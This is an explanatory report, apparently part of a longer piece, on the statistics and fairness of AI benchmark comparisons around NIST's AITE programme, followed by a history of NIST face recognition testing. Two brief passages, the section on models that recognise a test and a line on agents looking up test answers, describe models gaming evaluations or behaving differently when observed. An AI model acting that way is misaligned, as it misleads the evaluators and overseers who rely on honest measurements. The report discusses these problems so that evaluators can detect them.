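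Some other intervals work better when a test records no errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) simulated 80,000 tests with 3 to 100 questions each. Bootstrap intervals and the usual textbook intervals contained the true score less often than they should have, and the textbook intervals had zero width when a model got all the questions right or all of them wrong. The Wilson interval, a 1927 formula for right-or-wrong data, performed well. If a model raises no false alarms in 3,000 trials, the Wilson interval for its false alarm rate runs from 0 to about 0.13%.

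*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) also found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow in nearly all tests with fewer than 100 items. AITE's tests are much larger, so the bootstrap is probably adequate for the quantum and genome scores, but not for the public-safety score, which depends heavily on a few errors.

Treating related trials as independent can also make an interval too narrow. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get several of its questions wrong, so those answers provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones. When Miller accounted for this, the standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves a score, was three times as large.

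AITE may have the same problem, since NIST took the frames from videos and the quantum images from larger diagrams. If 20 trials came from one badly lit video, a model might fail all 20 for the same reason. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole videos instead of single trials. NIST has not published the number of videos or how it handles related trials.

### What the score is an estimate of

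An interval also depends on what the score is meant to measure. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in February 2026 as guidance AI 800-3, distinguishes two measures. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the exact questions in a test. Generalised accuracy is its performance on the wider set of similar questions from which the test might have been drawn.

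The estimates of benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy are often nearly the same, but their intervals differ. If NIST reran a model on the same 3,000 public-safety trials, the score would change only because the model sometimes answers the same question differently. With 3,000 new trials, the score would also change because some would be easier or harder, so the interval for generalised accuracy has to be wider. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

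NIST does not specify in AITE's test documents which of the two it is measuring. Resampling the trials suits generalised accuracy because it treats them as a sample from a larger set, but that set contains only similar material. For the public-safety test, it would be more scripted videos like these, and real emergencies might look quite different. The warning in NIST's *FAQs* about applying results to new data and tasks is therefore needed even when the interval is narrow.

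AI 800-3 also covers a more ambitious method, the generalised linear mixed model. In its simplest form, it gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty, and relates them to the probability p of a right answer:

log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

A model with an ability of 1 would have a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. The software finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the answers. Keller and colleagues tried the method on 22 leading language models and three public tests. It often gave narrower uncertainty intervals than simple averages, but it relies on more assumptions about the data, and the evaluator has to check those assumptions.

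The method can also separate differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of the models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of reasoning problems, one on simple tables and one on logical fallacies. The models tended to get a given table question either right or wrong every time, but changed their answers more often on the fallacy questions. Asking several times and taking the most common answer might therefore help with the fallacy questions but do little for the table questions, even though the average scores were the same.

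Difficulty estimates could also help NIST find faulty trials in AITE. If strong models repeatedly failed a genome trial that weak ones passed, an expert could check the trial's label. NIST would need results from more models to do this well.

### Comparing two models on the same trials

Suppose two invented models, A and B, each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A gets 800 right and B gets 770. Their answers overlap as follows:

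| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| A right | 740 | 60 |
| A wrong | 30 | 170 |

Taken separately, A scores 80%, with a 95% interval of 77.5% to 82.5%, and B scores 77%, with an interval of 74.4% to 79.6%. Two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, as these do, so overlap is a crude test for a tie, though many readers would rely on it.

A better method is to calculate an interval for the difference between the scores. If only the totals are available, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. For A and B, it is 1.84 percentage points. The 95% interval for A's lead runs from −0.6 to +6.6 points, so the two could be equally good.

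In a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts B's result from A's on each question, which gives +1 on 60 questions, −1 on 30 and 0 on the other 910. The average difference is still 3 points, but its standard error is only 0.94 points. The interval now runs from about +1.2 to +4.8 points, so A is clearly ahead on this kind of question.

The pairing works because A and B mostly get the same questions wrong. In the separate scores, the 170 questions that both models got wrong add uncertainty, since another set of questions might contain more or fewer of them. In the paired comparison they cancel out, leaving the 90 questions that only one model got right. If A and B were equally good, each would be right on about 45 of these, and a split as uneven as 60 to 30 would occur only about twice in a thousand tests. This is the idea behind McNemar's test, a standard method for paired right-or-wrong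 answers.

The evaluator would need almost four times as many questions to match the precision of the paired comparison without pairing. Pairing helps less if the models tend to fail on different questions. Miller calculated that, under fairly typical assumptions, a paired test needs about 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference.

AITE is well suited to paired comparisons because every model faces the same trials. But readers cannot make paired comparisons from a leaderboard that gives only each model's score and interval. If a second model's interval were as wide as Example Model 1's, the two scores would have to differ by about 0.016 on the genome test, or about 0.042 on the quantum test, before a reader could be confident that the gap was real. NIST could probably detect smaller differences because it has the individual answers.

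A larger leaderboard also produces more apparent differences by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, so 100 tests allow 4,500 comparisons. If all the models were equally good, a 5% significance threshold would produce about 225 false differences. Evaluators can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) applied such a correction to a published table of nine language models' scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were too small to count as real differences. Only the total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired method. A paired method, which uses the individual answers, might have shown that some of those three gaps were real.

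NIST could publish a right-or-wrong record for every trial, under an anonymous number and without the images. That would let anyone make paired comparisons, but a developer that had kept the questions and its own model's answers could also use the record to work out the correct answer to every yes-or-no trial. NIST could avoid this by calculating the paired differences itself and publishing only those, with their intervals.

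## When do identical criteria fail to give a fair comparison?

The usual argument for a common test is that every model gets the same data, the same prompt and the same metric, so a difference in score must be a difference between the models. But the conclusion also depends on several other conditions:

- The prompt suits every model equally well.
- The rest of the setup, such as the harness and the limit on thinking, does not favour any model.
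- The developer submitted the version that customers get, and did not choose it because it got lucky in earlier tests.
- The model behaves in the test as it does in normal use.

Even if all of these conditions hold, the result applies only to the task tested. AITE's rules fix the data, the prompt and the metric, but they cannot guarantee the other conditions.

### One model, three sets of scores

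In late 2024, government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same public tests on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. All three belonged to the new International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* reports that the institutes got different scores.

On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same examples. Their first results still differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes compared code and transcripts and found that they had set different limits on the length of the reasoning and extracted the final answers differently. After they removed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

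The institutes deliberately chose different prompts for SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which the text does not answer some of the questions. The model scored 82.7 with the US team's prompt, which gave detailed instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning. It scored 73.3 with the UK team's basic instructions and 77.5 with Singapore's, which added four examples. The UK and US teams reported margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, so a reader who saw only one result could not tell that another reasonable prompt could change the score by nine points.

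NIST can avoid the GSM8K problem in AITE by running every model with the same software, but the comparison can still be unfair. For example, a low limit on reply length doesn't affect a model that answers immediately but may cut off one that reasons at length.

### Prompts that favour some models

A better test of whether a prompt can favour some models is to change it for many models at once. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *QCalEval*, with a task similar to AITE's quantum test. They collected 243 samples of calibration plots from 22 kinds of experiment and asked 18 models six types of question about them. Physicists use these charts to check and adjust quantum computers.

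In the most practical question, the model had to diagnose the experiment by choosing a status, such as success or no signal. Cao and colleagues first gave the models only the plot and some written background. They then repeated the question with one labelled example plot for each possible status. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Model | Type | Without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---:|---:|
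| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 71.2 | 89.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 60.5 | 89.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 42.8 | 73.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Open-weight | 62.1 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Open-weight | 55.6 | 42.4 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Open-weight | 52.3 | 33.9 |
| Ising Calibration 1 | Open-weight | 75.3 | 42.4 |

All seven closed models improved when given examples, while eight of the ten general-purpose open-weight models got worse. Qwen3.5 397B beat Claude Haiku 4.5 by about 13 points without examples but lost to it by about 31 points with them. Both models were tested under the same conditions each time, so an evaluator could have defended either ranking as fair.

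The last model in the table comes from NVIDIA, whose researchers led the study. NVIDIA trained it specially for calibration plots, and it had the best diagnosis score of all 18 models when the prompt contained no examples. With examples, it scored below every closed model. Cao and colleagues published both results, but a less open sponsor could have chosen the prompt that favored its own model.

The number of images in the prompts only partly explained the problem. In a further experiment, Cao and colleagues varied the number of examples from zero to five. Gemini's score rose from 44 to 85 and Gemma's from 49 to 82, but the Qwen models did best with one example and got worse with more. In a separate task with only one example, nearly all the models improved. The weaker models can apparently learn from a single reference image but struggle to compare several.

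That weakness would matter to a laboratory that wanted to use past experiments as examples, but much less to one that planned to show the model a single plot. Some kinds of experiment had as few as two samples, so the study is weak evidence about any one of them, but the overall swings are too large to be chance.

In AITE's three-image public-safety test, a poor score could mean that a model does not recognise emergencies, or that it cannot relate the images to each other. NIST could find out which by also asking about single images.

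Small changes in wording can also affect results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes more than 500 test runs with 14 leading models working as agents, meaning they carried out tasks in several steps. The agents often coped with technical faults, such as a service that timed out, but could fail when someone reworded a request without changing its meaning. AITE's short questions leave less room for this problem, but NIST could check for it by running each test with several versions of the prompt.

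### Harness, tools and thinking time

Bhowmick, Rahmatpour and colleagues, in *VariantBench*, tested 11 models on 118 genetics tasks, such as finding variants in sequencing data and interpreting them. They ran each model in two or three harnesses and gave it three attempts at every task. Some harnesses came from the model's own developer, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Another, called Pi, ran all 11 models. These were the top seven in Pi:

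| Model | Tasks passed in Pi | Tasks passed in its best harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.1% | 42.1% (Pi) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.2% | 42.1% (Codex) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 38.1% | 38.7% (Claude Code) |
| Grok 4.5 | 37.6% | 38.1% (mini-swe-agent) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37.0% | 37.0% (Pi) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 35.3% | 35.3% (Pi) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 34.7% | 38.7% (Codex) |

The harness made little difference to most models' scores. The largest gap was four points, for GPT-5.6 Terra, which moved it from seventh place in Pi to joint third when each model used its best harness. Even that gap may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the top score extended about eight points either side.

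The choice of tools mattered even less. Bhowmick and colleagues replaced a computing environment containing about 170 scientific software packages with a minimal one. Claude Opus 4.8's score went from 42.1% to 43.8% and GPT-5.5's from 29.7% to 29.9%. Neither change was statistically significant. But the agents could write and run their own code in both environments, and the gap between a model that can do this and one that can only reply in text is much bigger.

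Tools also give models more ways to cheat. An agent with internet access might look up the answers to a public test. NIST recommends that evaluators close such loopholes, state the rules clearly in the prompt and agree on standard limits for each test. Otherwise one evaluator may accept a shortcut that another counts as cheating. AITE's secret data makes answers harder to look up, but NIST would still need to give every model the same access to tools.

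#### How much thinking to allow

Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they work through a problem before answering. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which ran the 2024 exercise under an earlier name, reports in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) that more effort generally improves the score and costs more. It notes that the benefit varies by subject and can be especially large in advanced mathematics.

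Suppose model A scores 70% and model B scores 62% with a limit of 2,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). With a limit of 20,000, A scores 74% and B scores 85%. Both models get the same limit each time, but the choice of limit determines which one scores higher.

An equal limit is hard to define. The same number of tokens may cost ten times as much from a large model as from a small one, and the same number of seconds favours models that run on faster chips. A hospital that pays for each answer might prefer an equal budget in dollars, while an emergency service might prefer an equal time limit. NAAIMES recommends publishing the effort setting with the result, but NIST has not included it among the details it plans to show on AITE's leaderboard.

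#### Differences in how a model runs

Two companies can offer the same open-weight model and get different results from it. One may accept shorter inputs, or quantise the model, storing its parameters with less precision to save memory. Faulty software can also make a model worse without stopping it from answering.

To catch such problems, NAAIMES suggests that evaluators first run a few questions and compare the scores with results that the developer or others have published. NIST cannot do this with AITE's questions, because they are secret and nobody else has results on them. It could run a short public test on the same setup first. If a model did much worse than its developer had reported, NIST could look for a fault before using the secret data.

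### Identical conditions or each model's best

NAAIMES advises evaluators always to score every model in the same way, but to decide whether to give every model the same prompt and settings based on what they want to find out.

A test under identical conditions measures how well each model works in one particular setup, which suits a buyer who has already built that setup and needs to choose a model for it. A test under each model's best conditions estimates what the model can do when someone knows how to use it. This is more useful for finding dangerous abilities, because an attacker would keep trying after a prompt failed. In UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the network's members agreed that either best-case or expected everyday performance can be right to test, depending on the objective.

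The choice of prompt can change the size of the gap between two models as well as its direction. If Cao and colleagues had used whichever of their two prompts worked better for each model on the diagnosis question, Claude Haiku 4.5 would have scored 73.1 and Qwen3.5 397B 55.6. Haiku's lead would have been 17.5 points, compared with 31 when both models were given examples.

However, nobody can be sure they have found the conditions under which a model performs best. If an evaluator spends a week on one model's prompt and an afternoon on another's, the difference in scores will partly reflect the difference in effort. Developers know their own models well, so letting them write the prompts could help, but it would favour companies with more engineers. One compromise is to allow the same number of attempts at writing a prompt for each model.

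Evaluators can also fit a prompt too closely to the test questions. NAAIMES therefore tells them to choose prompts and settings using separate data, and calls failure to do so one of the most common and consequential mistakes. As a starting point, it suggests using a few questions for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score.

This would make the final score less precise on a small test. If NIST kept a quarter of the 641 patches in AITE's quantum test for the final score, it would have about 160, and the interval would be roughly twice as wide. NAAIMES adds that the percentages are only a rule of thumb, and that a very large test needs a smaller share for tuning. NIST could also give developers a separate practice set, let each write a prompt, and publish the score from that prompt beside the score from the standard one.

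#### What NIST's draft guidance recommends

In January 2026, NIST published a draft of AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sets out voluntary practices for choosing tests, running them and reporting the results. CAISI wrote it for technical staff, including those at companies that test their own models.

According to the Princeton comment, the draft asks evaluators to consider comparability, realistic conditions, cost and how far to optimise a model's performance. These aims often conflict. A plain prompt may make models easy to compare but be unlike anything a customer would write, while a realistic agent test may cost too much to repeat.

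The draft also tells evaluators to document their settings, and discusses tests of how sensitive a score is to the prompt. It warns that a statistical analysis may not account for the prompt format or the environment in which a model works. In the SQuAD results, for example, the published margins together covered less than a tenth of the difference between the British and American scores. Princeton's researchers want NIST to go further and recommend repeated runs, reworded prompts and reports of how severe a system's failures are.

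#### Equal conditions across languages

The international network's exercises show that it is hard to keep test conditions equal across languages. In the first exercise, the US institute tested Llama in 14 languages but always gave the worked examples in English. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. Using the same English examples throughout may have widened the gap, and the network suggested writing examples in each language in future.

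A second exercise tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages (Australian Department of Industry, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). In the third, which covered agents, members tested two models for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026).

Both models worked in the same simple harness and could choose from the same simulated tools. Some of the original tests had used a language model to imitate the tools, so the same action could produce different results. The team wrote those tools by hand to keep them consistent across languages. Equivalent conditions in two languages are not always identical, so the team also had to decide which parts of the tools' code to translate. A French user's files would probably have French names, for example, but programming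 commands are usually in English.

The exercise used two other models and human annotators to judge the agents' behaviour, because a judge can make mistakes too. Cao and colleagues used two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge the written answers in QCalEval. Both models were also being tested, and might have given higher scores to answers in their own style. AITE avoids this problem by comparing short answers with a fixed key.

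### Choosing the best of several versions

Developers often build several versions of a model before they release one. If they can test them all and publicise only the best score, that score will usually be too high, even if the versions are equally good.

Suppose a company has ten versions that would each get 80% of questions right in the long run. It tests each one on its own random set of 1,000 questions. The standard error of each score is:

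√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) = 0.0126, or about 1.26 percentage points

The highest of ten independent, normally distributed scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The company can therefore expect its best score to be about 80 + 1.54 × 1.26, or 81.9%, a gain of almost two points without any improvement in its models. It would outscore a rival that submitted a single, better model, with a true score of 81%, about three times in four.

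With 27 versions, the expected gain would be about 2.5 points. It would be smaller if all the versions answered the same questions, because they would tend to get the same ones wrong. If the company tested the top-scoring version again on new questions, its score would fall back to 80% on average.

#### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a popular website that ranks models by public vote. A user enters a prompt, sees replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) examined data on 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they released. Meta tested 27 versions before it launched Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

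Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya Vision 8B, without telling the site. One copy was rated 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference was statistical noise. That is correct, since with intervals of about 21 points either side, two copies of the same model would differ by about 12 points on average, and a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But the reply does not answer the criticism, because a company that can choose its best score benefits from this noise.

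The two sides disagree more about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues reported inconsistent results from their simulation, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in their summary of the findings and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena objected that the simulation relied on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. It estimated the gain from 50 versions at around 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in.

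If the scores follow a normal distribution, the three estimates imply standard deviations of about 65, 27 and 5 points. The two higher figures make sense only if the versions differ in quality, in which case much of the gain is genuine because the company has found its best model. Luck alone could more plausibly explain LMArena's lower figure, although its estimate matters most when the top models have similar scores and a few points can decide which ranks first.

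LMArena also said that any developer could test several versions, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It promised to mark some scores as provisional until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since many of the critics worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. The software developer and blogger Simon Willison thought an earlier reply from the Arena had missed the main point, that companies could hide their weaker results.

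Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score and limiting the number of private versions, for example to three at a time. AITE's rule that NIST publishes all results would deal with much of the problem, because readers could see if a company had made ten attempts. But AITE has no new votes coming in to correct a lucky score, so the winner keeps its advantage if the questions stay the same. NIST already limits repeat submissions in its face recognition tests, and a similar limit would be useful here.

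#### The tested version and the one on sale

A score is also of little use to customers if they cannot buy the model that was tested. Singh and colleagues pointed out that the version on the Arena's leaderboard did not have to match the one available to the public. A developer might tune one version to please voters and sell another that is cheaper to run.

The version can also change after an honest test, since companies often update a model without renaming it. NAAIMES advises evaluators to record the exact version, the company that ran it and all the settings. Buyers can then ask whether they will get the same version. If NIST listed only a product name, they would have to trust that they were getting the version that was tested.

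### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when its input suggests it is being tested. A question with a trial number and an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no" looks more like an exam than a message from a customer. NAAIMES warned in July 2026 that such clues can affect a model's behaviour and make a result less representative of normal use.

Some models mention in their reasoning that they may be in a test, and NAAIMES recommends that evaluators report this with the score. But a model may also recognize that it could be in a test without mentioning it, and according to NAAIMES, researchers do not yet have an established way to measure this.

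A model's ability to detect that it is being tested is probably a more serious problem for safety tests than for AITE's opening tasks. A model that detects a safety test might refuse a request that it would accept from a customer. Detecting a test does not help a model read a genome image if it lacks the ability, but it could still affect how much effort the model makes, and one model might detect tests more often than another. An evaluator can check for this by putting the same question into a more natural request and comparing the answers.

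### From a narrow task to other work

A fair comparison on one task may still be a poor guide to performance on another. NIST cautions that AITE results "should not be expected to be similar to new data and tasks". It hopes that wider conclusions will sometimes be possible once the programme has many more tests.

Even small changes to a task can alter the ranking. In QCalEval, GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 18 models at describing a plot (90.9), but only 54.7 when Cao and colleagues asked whether a curve drawn through the data was reliable. Gemma 4 31B scored 85.6 and 82.7 on the same two tasks. A laboratory that chose GPT-5.4 for its descriptions could be disappointed if it also used the model to check its results.

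Pass rates varied even more across the genetics tasks in VariantBench. They averaged 72.6% for tasks about how an individual's genes function, but 16.5% for checking the quality of samples and genotypes. They averaged 39.9% for tasks with data from Illumina sequencing machines and 15.3% for those with data from Oxford Nanopore machines, though other differences between the tasks may explain part of that gap. Still, a model that did well on AITE's genome images might do badly in a hospital with different equipment, or when it had to find the variants itself.

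Training a model for one kind of test can raise its score on that test much more than it improves its other abilities. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test with similar prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model as the judge, so the result does not show how much a company could gain on the Arena itself.

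Keeping the test data secret helps prevent companies from copying AITE's answers, but not from specialising in its tasks. A company can read the public task descriptions, collect its own quantum images or scripted emergency videos, and train a model on them. That would be a sensible way to build a product for those jobs, but a buyer with a different job would learn more from testing the leading models on a sample of its own work.

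## What did face recognition testing show about voluntary submission?

NIST has tested face recognition software since 2000, and by 2018 most of the industry was taking part, although no law required it. The tests gave buyers scores they could compare and exposed large differences in error rates between demographic groups. But Amazon did not submit Rekognition, the service it sold to police, and NIST could not require it to.

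The first test covered five companies, according to *Who Has the Best Face Recognition?*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. NIST ran occasional rounds until 2014, then opened a permanent test, the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT), that developers could enter whenever they were ready, Identity Week reported. NIST has since split the FRVT in two, and the part that covers recognition is now the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE). The submission procedures stayed the same, according to NIST's web page *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, updated 2025).

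### How the test works

Face recognition software does one of two jobs. In one-to-one verification, it checks whether two photographs show the same person, as a phone does when it unlocks. In one-to-many identification, it searches a collection of photographs, called a gallery, for the person in a new photograph.

A developer first signs NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), which rules out anonymous entry. It then sends its algorithm as a compiled library, a file that NIST can run without seeing how the software works. Entry is free, though the developer pays its own engineers to adapt the software to NIST's API.

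*Still Face and Iris 1:1 Verification Application Programming Interface (API)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2023) requires verification software to load its settings, turn each photograph into a template (a numerical description in the developer's own format), and compare two templates to produce a similarity score. A score at or above a chosen threshold counts as a match. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, in which the software matches two different people, but increases false negatives, in which it fails to match two photographs of the same person.

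Each submission goes through five stages, which Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*, list in order:

1. **Validation:** NIST checks that the software gives the same outputs on its machines as on the developer's.
2. **Timing:** NIST checks the speed. In the 2023 rules for verification, the software may take 1.5 seconds to process a small photograph and 0.1 milliseconds to compare two templates, on one processor core. Both limits apply to the median time.
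3. **Full evaluation:** NIST runs the software on its sequestered photographs.
4. **Report generation:** NIST prepares the results.
5. **Publication:** NIST posts them under the developer's name.

Validation greatly reduces the risk that a faulty installation causes a bad score. If the software is too slow, NIST asks for a faster version and posts no accuracy results.

To protect the photographs, NIST also bars the software from learning from them or contacting any server. If NIST detects an attempt to connect, it will stop all of that organisation's tests and delete the organisation's reports. NIST limits developers to one submission every four months, partly to save computing time and partly to slow attempts to tune software to the test. At that rate, a company would need almost nine years to submit 27 versions, the number of models Meta tested on Chatbot Arena before it launched Llama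 4.

### What common testing revealed

#### Search errors fell sharply

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2018), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*, reported on 127 algorithms from about 40 developers. They repeated a test from 2013 exactly, searching for people in a gallery of 1.6 million. These were the lowest miss rates in each year:

| What counted as a miss | October 2013 | June 2018 | Reduction |
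|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right person not among the first 20 candidates | 2.9% | 0.15% | 19-fold |
| Right person not ranked first | 4.1% | 0.23% | 18-fold |
| Right person not above a strict threshold | 9.7% | 1.6% | 6-fold |

NIST announced that the software had become 20 times better at searching, which is about right for the first two measures. Those measures suit a detective who can look through a list of candidates. The third measure suits an office that checks thousands of driving licence applications a day and can review only a few matches by hand. Its threshold allowed a false match in one of every 1,000 searches for people who were not in the gallery.

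The ranking of developers also depended on the measure. In a newer test with a gallery of 12 million people, Microsoft's entry failed to rank the right person first in 0.45% of searches. With a strict threshold, it missed the right person in 15.8% of searches, while entries from two Chinese developers, SIAT and Yitu, missed 10.7% and 12.4%.

Grother and colleagues attributed the improvement since 2013 to deep convolutional neural networks, a machine-learning method that had replaced older techniques. Much of that improvement would probably have happened without NIST. The test more clearly showed how much the choice of developer mattered, since error rates in the same scenario ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50%. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, nevertheless reported that 0.2% of searches by all the algorithms had failed, although only the best algorithms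 achieved that rate.

#### Errors differed between groups of people

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, December 2019) compared error rates by sex, age, and race or country of birth. It tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

False-positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false-negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than three. In verification with good-quality photographs, false positives were most common for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa, and least common for Eastern Europeans. False positives were also two to five times as common for women as for men.

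Most systems apply the same threshold to everyone. If an algorithm gives higher similarity scores to pairs of different people from one group, more of those pairs pass the threshold and become false matches.

Some search algorithms had no detectable difference in false positives between groups, including one from NEC that was among the most accurate, so the differences were not inevitable. Several algorithms developed in China had low false-positive rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter, though the study did not test causes. An audit of one product could not have shown how widely results varied between developers.

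People drew opposite conclusions from the same data. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argued that the best algorithms had "vanishingly small differences" and that journalists had given too much weight to the other algorithms. Daniel Castro, an ITIF vice president, told the U.S. House of Representatives in January 2020 that ten times an error rate of 0.01% was still only 0.1%.

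The number of false matches also depends on how many searches are run. In a million searches for people who are not in the gallery, a false-positive rate of 0.01% produces 100 false matches, and a rate 100 times as high produces 10,000. ITIF's argument is useful to a buyer who can choose one of the best algorithms, but a traveller or a suspect cannot choose which one a government uses.

#### Where accuracy stands now

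The one-to-one test included more than 350 algorithms by March 2026. Biometric Update, a trade publication, reported that an algorithm from Iris ID ranked 112th on border photographs. It missed 1.08% of true matches at a threshold that allowed one false match per million comparisons of different people.

ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives NEC's miss rate in one-to-many search as 0.15%, with one false match allowed per 1,000 searches. The 2018 strict-threshold figure of 1.6% may come from a different gallery, so the difference between the two rates does not measure progress exactly.

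In August 2026, the French company Idemia announced that it ranked first in all the mugshot searches, including one with a gallery of 12 million people. It also reported over 40% fewer errors on visa photographs than its 2025 entry, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). Companies choose which results to advertise, so a buyer should look up the category closest to its own use in NIST's full tables.

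### Prototypes, photographs and people

NIST's agreement requires only that an entry be stable and follow the test plan, not that it be on sale. A company could therefore submit a research prototype and sell something else. Charles Romine, who directed NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, told the House that the agency tested mathematical algorithms, not systems in the field.

This gap can matter even for a government's own system. At another U.S. House of Representatives (2020) hearing, in February, a member said that, as far as they understood, NIST's demographic report had not covered the algorithm US border control was then using. If so, the report could not show how accurate that system was.

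Critics also objected that the test photographs differed from those in everyday use. The demographic study's images came from working government systems for arrests, visas, immigration and border crossings, so they were realistic for those purposes. The study included no images from the internet or surveillance video, but Grother and colleagues' 2018 search tests did include webcam pictures and frames from surveillance-style video.

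Image quality had a large effect on results. In the 2018 tests, at least 10% of images showed significant ageing or were of poor quality. The software often still found the right person in these cases, but with a similarity score too low to tell the match from a false one.

The people who use the software also affect the outcome. Police often set no threshold, so every search returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps 50, even if the right person is not in the gallery. An officer then decides whether any of them match. NIST's tests do not measure how well officers do this.

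Stanford HAI (2020), a university institute for AI research, argued that testing how accurate systems are in operation would need help from vendors and users as well as academic laboratories. Grother and colleagues likewise advised system owners to test their own algorithms on their own images.

### The dispute over Amazon's Rekognition

In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) tested Amazon's Rekognition without the company's help by comparing members of Congress with a database of mugshots. It published the result in *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots*. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the threshold for a match too low.

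In January 2019, a study by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and a colleague found that Amazon's Rekognition classified darker-skinned women as men 31% of the time. Microsoft's software did so 1.5% of the time, VentureBeat reported. Matt Wood, an executive at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, objected in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition* that guessing someone's gender is a different function from recognising them. He added that the study had used an outdated version of Rekognition.

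Grother and colleagues later made the same distinction between the two functions, so Wood was right on that point. But they found demographic differences in most of the recognition algorithms they tested, and they had no results for Amazon's. Wood cited an internal test in which Rekognition produced no false matches between politicians and a set of a million images at the recommended 99% confidence setting. That test did not compare Rekognition with competitors on NIST's photographs. At least one customer, a sheriff's office, said it set no confidence threshold, according to Biometric Update.

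#### Amazon's reason and its critics' answer

Wood gave two versions of Amazon's reason for staying out of NIST's test. In the first, preserved in Biometric Update's *Amazon finds zero false positives in Rekognition testing*, he said that NIST tested "a simple computer vision model" in isolation, while Rekognition combined several models and data systems. On 1 February, AWS changed the text to say that Rekognition ran on a large cloud system and could not be "downloaded" for testing elsewhere. AWS offered to work with NIST on testing it through Amazon's API.

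The Washington Post, which Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos owns, noted Amazon's absence when NIST published the demographic study. A month later, Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute, told the House that Amazon had refused to submit its algorithm. She doubted the technical excuse because Amazon was "a multibillion-dollar company" that had managed other impressive feats. She argued that, whatever the reason, companies could decide what the public learned about their software.

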